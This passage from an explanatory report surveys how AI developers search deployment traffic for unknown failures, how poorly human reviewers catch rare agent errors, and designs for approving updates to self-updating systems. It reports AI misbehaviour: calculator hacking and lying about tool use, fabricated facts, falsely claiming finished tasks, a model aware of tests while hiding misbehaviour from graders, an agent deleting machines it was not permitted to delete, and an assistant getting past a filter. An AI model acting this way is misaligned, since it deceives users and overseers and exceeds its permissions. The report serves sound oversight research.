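The larger gap is that such accounts would leave out any fault that neither users nor the company had found. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote theirs to explain faults that their users had already noticed, and Cursor chose to describe two that it had already fixed, in a post that also promoted its product.

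## Searching production traffic for unknown failures

A fault that nobody has noticed may be visible in the records of a system's conversations. In 2026 OpenAI published two methods for finding such faults in ChatGPT's records. In the first, a new model responds to old conversations before it is released. The second is a search for conversations in which the user grew unhappy. Language models do most of the reading in both methods.

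### Replaying old conversations

Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had worked on the 2024 experiments with simulated users, later studied real ones at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a message from the user and delete everything after it.
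2. Have the candidate model, the one the company may release, write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the company's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a measurement for each kind, in this case a written instruction to a grading model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for real use.
5. If the company releases the model, apply the same measurements to its real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

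Testers give the candidate model requests that users actually made, in the same proportions, so they don't have to imagine where it might fail. The model also gets fewer cues that it is being tested. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real use, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

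The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of unacceptable content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

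For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release. These final forecasts were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### How accurate the forecasts were

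OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made up of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of unacceptable content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

The simulation is probably better than the older test, but the headline figures overstate the size and certainty of the difference. They cover only 13 cases, and only four of those come from the blind forecasts, where the simulation was right every time and the older test twice. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremism, where it had recorded no violations by any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

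The researchers had also predicted that simulation would beat the simple assumption that each behaviour stays as common as it was in the previous model. The results did not support this. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These figures, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
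|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often. It also predicted fewer needless requests for confirmation, a habit similar to one Cursor found in Composer. But it wrongly predicted a large drop in fabricated facts, and this error almost exactly cancelled out the success on tools in the overall score. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

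A forecast of no change is hard to beat when most rates barely change, but it can never predict a rise. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine, because its errors were often larger than the change itself. Its typical error was modest, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts.

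### How rare a new failure can be

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about 0.003% of its replies. They tested this after release by running the auditor on about 700,000 real conversations. The threshold rests on an assumption that the auditor finds any kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is then the rate at which

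P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000) = 0.005

This gives θ ≈ 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. The rule of three would give a bound nearly seven times lower, but it applies only if the auditor can recognise a failure from a single case.

The auditor found nothing new, which fits the prediction. However, a new failure just below the threshold could still occur in 28 of the support assistant's million daily conversations. The assumption about the auditor is also largely untested, because Williams and colleagues know of only one new kind of misbehaviour in these four deployments that could have tested it, and it was fairly common.

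### Calculator hacking

That one case appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A user who saw that ChatGPT had run a search might reasonably think the answer came from a source, when the model had only done arithmetic. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking. It was GPT-5.1's most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

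When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations from GPT-5, the auditor identified calculator hacking, which was not on its list. The older conversations did not contain the behaviour, so it must have come from the new model. This is good evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can expose a new behaviour, but the test was retrospective and the researchers already knew there was something to find.

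Calculator hacking had its own grader by the time of GPT-5.4, but the forecast was still badly wrong. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled. An operator who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

To find the source of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulation. Most of the large errors, including this one, came from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from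 the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. Failures that involve misusing a tool may be especially sensitive to such differences.

OpenAI now uses the method routinely. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later family of models, reports no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the GPT-5.4 simulation had shown hardly any either. OpenAI had also changed the simulation too much to fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 remains the main blind test.

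### Following the user's mood

Deployment simulation discards everything after the chosen message, including the user's reaction, which is where the other method starts. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to judge past ChatGPT conversations without giving them a list of faults to look for. The models first looked for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. Finally, they grouped the diagnoses to find common causes.

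In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but it was unclear whether to delete whole rows. ChatGPT's macro deleted whole rows, and the user complained that all the data had disappeared. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. A third user lost patience after ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, a problem that a reviewer would have missed by reading only one of the messages.

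As a check, Sheahan compared the judges' findings across models. The judges found that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o and made fewer false statements, which matched public complaints and OpenAI's tests.

Sheahan also compared the judges with human experts, on a set of conversations that combined real use with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings agreed with the experts' labels better than those of o3, an older OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the still older o1. The newer judges also found more of the real problems while avoiding false alarms. The test set contained far more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of alerts would be correct in daily use. If a judge found a fault that the experts had overlooked, its rating would have been counted as an error.

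Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. This is useful for deciding what to read first, but a search limited to such conversations could miss most violations. Suppose that the mood worsens in one conversation in ten. Those conversations would then contain

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

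of all the conversations with violations, and the other 82% would be ones where the user seemed no unhappier.

Many of the failures in earlier sections would fall into that larger group. Flattery, insecure code and false booking confirmations can all leave a user content, at least for a while. Calculator hacking often produces a correct answer. Someone who asks for forbidden help and gets it has no reason to complain, and a person harmed by that help may never appear in the conversation. Sheahan describes one such case, in which ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. The judges flagged it, in what Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, only because they mistook the pleas in the message for the user's own distress.

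OpenAI used mood only to choose conversations for closer study and did not train the model to improve mood. A self-updating system that learns from approval, however, trains on something close to it. Its updates would tend to remove the failures that annoy people and leave the rest, so the judges would find fewer and fewer failures even if the system was getting no safer. The booking assistant that learned to get past a filter suggests this worry is realistic.

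### Public conversations for outside auditors

Both methods need private conversations that outside auditors normally can't see. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in private traffic.

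The old WildChat conversations worked better than one might expect. In the main study, forecasts based on them were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use. WildChat was less useful for comparing models. Forecasts based on it identified the better-behaved of two models only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

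Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the graders raised the average error for dishonest and similar behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Results were weakest for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a job. Errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a single greeting, so they bear little resemblance to long tasks with tools.

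Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the prompts. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, for the 11 models included in both. The judge was an OpenAI model, which may favour other OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same order, but it was also from OpenAI.

An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations to get a rough idea of a chatbot's common faults. For a self-updating system, the auditor would also need access to each new version. If the updates are stored in memory, even this access isn't enough, because a new account has no memories.

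### Repeating the search after every update

These studies compared fixed models released weeks or months apart. One part of ChatGPT did update itself at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose which model answered each question and kept training on signals such as users switching models. The studies did not examine the router separately, but it could have changed which conversations reached the Thinking models.

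Williams and colleagues also found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. They warn that changes to the standing instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. An operator who checks only when a new model comes out would miss changes between releases.

To apply deployment simulation to a self-updating system, an operator would have to generate new replies for every update, search them, and measure the known failures. Nearly all of this is automated and can run in parallel, so a company with enough computers could perhaps finish within Cursor's five-hour cycle. The infrastructure and existing graders can be reused, but a new kind of failure needs a new grader, and somebody has to check that it works.

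The comparison with real use is too slow for frequently updated models. For GPT-5.4, it used conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. On Cursor's schedule, about 33 newer versions would have appeared before that period began and about 100 before it ended. A shorter period would provide less evidence. If it covered only the roughly 208,000 conversations that each version of the support assistant handles, the threshold for new failures would rise from 0.003% to about 0.01%, or almost 100 failures a day.

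Small changes can also add up unnoticed, as the decline in Composer's rate of edits might have. Suppose that lying about tools starts at 65 cases per 100,000 replies and grows by 2% with each update, doubling in about a week. A simulation with 200,000 replies would contain about 130 cases, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 11, or 9%, so every update would pass a comparison with the one before it. The operator should instead run the current version and a much older one through the same simulation. OpenAI compares simulations of two models in this way for GPT-5.6, because errors that affect both largely cancel out.

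If each customer's assistant has its own memory, the simulation has to include that memory. Testing ten old conversations for each of 100,000 customers requires a million replies per round. The operator could limit testing to the assistants whose memory has changed most, but might then miss one bad note in an assistant that has otherwise hardly changed.

### What remains unseen

The candidate model writes only one reply per conversation, and the older model shaped everything before it, so failures that the new model would build up over many turns cannot appear. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result is reassuring for common faults but is little evidence about rare ones that need a long conversation. The forecast for emotional reliance, which one would expect to grow over time, was only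 a third of the real rate, though technical errors in the simulation may also explain the gap.

Tools are harder to simulate than conversation. An unreleased agent can't safely be tested on live systems, where it might delete something, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. At first, a judge shown one real and one simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. If an agent had just written itself a new tool, the simulator would have no past responses from that tool to consult.

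Such simulations may be less reliable for newer models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, while its predecessor received 73. The gap remained after OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. But the graders read the chain of thought, where Astra is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, so the drop could be partly due to failures they missed.

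The sample also leaves out many users. Williams and colleagues had no conversations from people who had refused the use of their data, from business accounts, from temporary chats or from other companies' products built on the models, and they excluded conversations with attached files. The simulation would miss a fault confined to any of these groups, however many replies it produced. Very rare faults would probably not appear in the sample.

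### Where people still decide

People choose which behaviours count as misbehaviour and write the rules the graders apply. They also have to notice mistakes in the analysis. After seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, the researchers found that they had recorded the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made their method look better than it was.

People also decide whether to release the model. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that sexual content breaking OpenAI's rules would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and the company judged this acceptable. In a separate simulation of employees' coding tasks, serious misbehaviour, defined as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, was more frequent than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real use inside the company found a similar increase. In one case, the model could not find three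 virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. OpenAI considered the overall rate low enough to release the model, and advised users to supervise it on long coding tasks.

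## Studies of people as reviewers

OpenAI's advice to supervise GPT-5.6 Sol on long coding tasks is useful only if the people who follow it can spot a rare mistake. Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Most research on how well people find rare things comes from psychology experiments in which people searched images for letters, weapons or tumours. In 2026 a few groups also tested how well people review the work of AI agents.

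### Rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner gave people an artificial baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of the same problem. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

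One explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. Habit may also contribute, since someone who has answered "nothing there" hundreds of times may press the key for that answer before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes the effect to this habit in some circumstances. Letting reviewers reopen a case they have just closed would help with errors caused by habit, but not with those caused by stopping early.

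Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, breast screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers, and rarity may account for about half of those misses.

People are also more likely to miss kinds of target that rarely appear. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When one of these was present, players found it 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely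 to Be Missed*.

Real failures are similarly rare for the support assistant's reviewers, at about 1% of alerts. If the reviewers missed the same share as the people in the 2005 experiment, they would miss three of the ten real failures each day. A kind of failure that occurred once a day would make up 0.1% of the alerts, and the game's players missed nearly three-quarters of items that rare. These figures are only a rough guide, because reading a transcript is a different task from scanning an image.

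### Wandering attention

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and traced most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Older research on vigilance, the ability to stay alert during a long watch, also suggests that people miss rare signals more often. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* cautions that those experiments used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a radiologist can study an image for as long as necessary. Someone reading saved transcripts can also take as long as necessary, but someone watching an agent work live is closer to the conditions of the older experiments.

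Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command that might do damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of these approvals with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the researchers were measuring. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check built on a language model blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

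The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest to click. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the automated check the default. Even so, a catch rate of one in seven for an obvious danger is very low, and a more realistic test would have to find a much higher rate for this kind of approval to be a dependable safeguard.

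### Deferring to the machine

People also tend to accept what an automated system tells them, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) draws on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. Experts make both kinds of error, and training does not reliably prevent them.

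If a monitor marks a faulty conversation as safe, a reviewer is therefore less likely to find the fault. The same is true of an agent's own report on its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for a pizza, and the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items. In a task about the cost of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

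The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the old display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is a reason not to judge a review tool by how much its users like it.

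### Checking without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how reviewers fail. The researchers gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. They had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

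Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. For example, one program left refunds out when it added up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not understand the result.

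Rarity can't explain these misses, since a third of the tasks had hidden defects. Reviewers would probably do worse if only one task in 100 had such a defect. Knowledge of the subject seemed to help, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may sharpen people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers' attention will soon return to normal after an incident.

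### What users approve and interrupt

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to run a command. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the commands are safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. They may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, people seem to think about a decision when it comes up once per task and depends on what they want.

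Careless approvals could do extra damage in a self-updating system. If the system treats approval as positive feedback, each dangerous command a user approves without careful review makes similar commands more likely.

As users gain experience with a coding agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by the 750th session. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between one user message and the next stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

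This is plausible, but a user who has turned off approvals has few other ways to stop a mistake, so interruptions could rise even if users aren't watching more closely. The reasons for interrupting are mostly practical. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data can't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were involved in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% of those in complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

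If a system updates itself, a user's trust by the 750th session rests mostly on the behaviour of earlier versions. The current version may not deserve that trust, and the user could not tell from their own experience when a version stopped deserving it.

### Three kinds of oversight in a biology laboratory

Experts with enough time can do much better than these users. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Their July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it beforehand with limits and instructions.

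Auditing revealed an error that the automatic score had missed. The researchers had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to compute an average for each fly and then average those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher found the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." An update that changed an agent's method in this way could pass a test that checked only the final number.

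Such audits take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh describe another team's experiment in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. An operator could have people read that much for only a small sample of tasks.

The lead researcher relied on a simple graph for monitoring. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the graph do not, the analysis has gone wrong somewhere. Checking the graph takes a few seconds and requires no reading of logs, but it catches only some faults. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

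The people steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it. With short instructions, the agent chose its own method, sometimes badly. Detailed instructions solved so much of the task for it that its success was no longer much evidence of its ability, and in one small trial they also made it more expensive to run.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. The laboratory is a favourable case because its staff were experts whose job was to study the agents' mistakes. They were also testing the agents, not supervising a service in daily use. The fieldwork provides no figures for how many faults they caught or missed.

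### Green's objection

Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' use of algorithms. He argues that people can't do the job these policies give them, as research on automation bias shows, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty systems. The promise of a human check reassures the public, and when a system does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who is better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm.

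This could also happen outside government, for example with Claude Code's approval requests. If a dangerous command deletes a customer's data, the log will record that a user approved it. But 86% of testers approved an obviously dangerous command, so that record is better evidence of a weak safeguard than of a careless user.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the agency's case.

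One reply is that people can judge harms that nobody anticipated. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise an agent while it works because no list of failures can be complete. That conclusion needs evidence that people notice the unlisted failures, which none of the experiments above tested. The best example of people noticing one is probably GPT-4o. Some of its expert testers felt that something was off, although none of the tests that OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy.

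Human judgement is also necessary where there is no fixed right answer, because an automated check can't apply a standard that its users have not settled on yet. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result changed as they watched the agent work, and they expect human review to remain important for this reason even as models improve.

Two further replies concern legitimacy and authority. Scientists trust a result partly because a colleague can explain and defend the method, and people affected by a decision may reasonably want someone who can answer for it. Someone also needs the authority to stop a system, whoever spots the fault. Green could accept both points, because they justify having people in charge of a system but don't show that a person reviewing individual outputs will catch its mistakes. Reviewers can provide legitimacy or control only if they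 have the time and power to act on their doubts.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Airports in many countries use threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. When a screener detects one of these planted threats, the system immediately identifies it as false. The system was designed to train and assess staff, but planted targets may also improve the search.

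Becker and colleagues tested planted targets with students who looked for a letter among similar shapes. In their third experiment, the students found 68.0% of the real targets without planted targets and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not increase. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common. In another experiment, students looked for two letters but the researchers planted only one, and the students got no better at finding the other. Planted examples of leaked personal data might therefore help reviewers find more leaks, but they probably wouldn't help with a kind of failure that nobody has identified.

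The method also takes time. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five real displays. At that rate, the support assistant's reviewers would have to read about 200 extra alerts a day, or 17 hours' work. The operator would also need to keep planted conversations out of the data a self-updating system learns from.

Sending reviewers a *pre-filtered queue* makes real failures a larger share of what they read. A second monitor could raise that share from 1% to 9% for the support assistant, which is still low by laboratory standards. Students in Becker and colleagues' study missed about a third of targets when each kind appeared in a tenth of displays. No study described here has measured how much such a filter improves people's review of language model systems.

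There is better evidence of a filter's drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage automated check. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. When blocked, the agent normally tries another approach, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The miss rates come from 52 real incidents that employees had stopped or that someone had flagged later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

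If two reviewers check each case, each misses 30% of failures, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 9%. But two people who are bored by the same queue, or who trust the same misleading log, will tend to miss the same failures. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. In the latter, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the two searchers worked together, so the study did not test independent readings. The same researchers also tried forcing people to answer more slowly, which failed too. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan, so an operator that already uses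 two readings may gain little by adding planted faults.

*Limits on workload* have the least direct support. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports Green's point that overseers are often "on a tight schedule". The decline during Anthropic's test suggests that shorter sessions would help, but not enough, because testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Time per case may matter more. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair. If the support assistant's alerts took 10.8 minutes each instead of five, a day's alerts would need 26 reviewers instead of 12.

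An update can also change how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For the two to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An operator who checks only that an update hasn't reduced accuracy could therefore miss an increase of about a third in reviewers' work.

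### Which tasks to give people

The case against asking people to approve every action is strong, because the direct evidence and the older research agree. The case against having people read random conversations to find a known, rare fault is almost as strong when an automated monitor can read all of them. People are better suited to investigating a few cases in depth, if they know the subject and have the tools to test their suspicions. They are also needed to decide what the system should do, including whether a strange but popular new behaviour is acceptable. The evidence for giving people these last two tasks is thinner, and consists mainly of fieldwork and individual cases.

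The findings on rarity, planted faults and second readings are borrowed almost entirely from studies of people searching images, often students looking for letters. The direct experiments involved short coding or web tasks, and none used a system that updated itself or tested employees who review strangers' conversations all day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds the same weakness across the field, where most work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

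An operator can fill part of this gap with its own data. If it plants 100 known failures among its reviewers' ordinary alerts and the reviewers catch 70, their true catch rate for failures of that kind is probably between 60% and 80%. The operator could repeat the test after a major update, when the reviewers' knowledge of the system is most likely to be out of date.

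## Designs for approving updates

People review a few well-prepared decisions better than a long stream of small ones. An operator whose system updates itself therefore has to choose which updates a person will examine and how to stop harmful ones that no one examines. There are six main designs, which an operator can combine. The speeds given are approximate.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence | Failures it catches best | Cost in speed |
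|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately tested versions | Company staff | Test results, expert testers' impressions, trials with some users | Large changes, including odd ones that nobody thought to measure | Days or weeks |
| Automatic gate for every change | Software, using staff's thresholds | Scores on set tests | Sudden losses in tested behaviour | Minutes or hours |
| Range of changes approved in advance | A regulator or the company approves the range, then the company applies it | A written plan, then test results for each change | Changes outside the plan | Slow at first, then fast |
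| Drift limit | Software triggers an evaluation, and evaluators decide what follows | Distance from a tested baseline | Gradual change | None until the system reaches the limit |
| Fixed safety components | Designers, before release | Proof that the learning parts can't alter or bypass the fixed ones | Breaches of rules that someone can write down | Very little |
| Human sign-off for goals and safety rules | A person with authority | The proposed change and the reasons for it | Open changes to goals or rules | Hours or days, but for few changes |

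### Testing versions or testing every change

Releasing updates as separate versions gives people time to notice something odd, as GPT-4o's expert testers did, although whoever decides on the release can still overrule them. A company can also release a new version to a few users first. If the support assistant's new version handled 1% of its million daily conversations, a day without failures would put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. A short trial like this mainly catches common faults, because that rate could still mean 300 failures a day after the full release.

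This design suits weights better than memory, which may change after every conversation. An automatic gate like Cursor's is faster, but testing every change to memory could cost more than running the service. Suppose 100,000 customers each have their own assistant, which stores five notes a day. Running 200 test requests for every note would take 100 million requests a day, 100 times the real traffic. Testing each assistant once a night would still take 20 million.

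Testing only what a new note is likely to affect would save the operator money, but a note can cause harm in an unrelated task, and the operator would have to guess which one. The gate also can't catch problems that its tests miss. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, checks on updates agreed with agents' later results only slightly more often than a coin toss would have.

### The FDA's change control plans

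In the United States, software that diagnoses or monitors patients can count as a medical device. A significant change to a device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This requirement is a poor fit for software that improves through frequent retraining. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA proposed an alternative in 2019 and Congress authorised it in 2022. A manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan. Once FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

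The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain. The current version, reissued in 2025, keeps the same three parts. One example in the 2024 version is software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable.

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. In this example, the manufacturer wants to retrain the software on more data so it raises fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. FDA recommends that the description include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It should also state how often updates will come, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.

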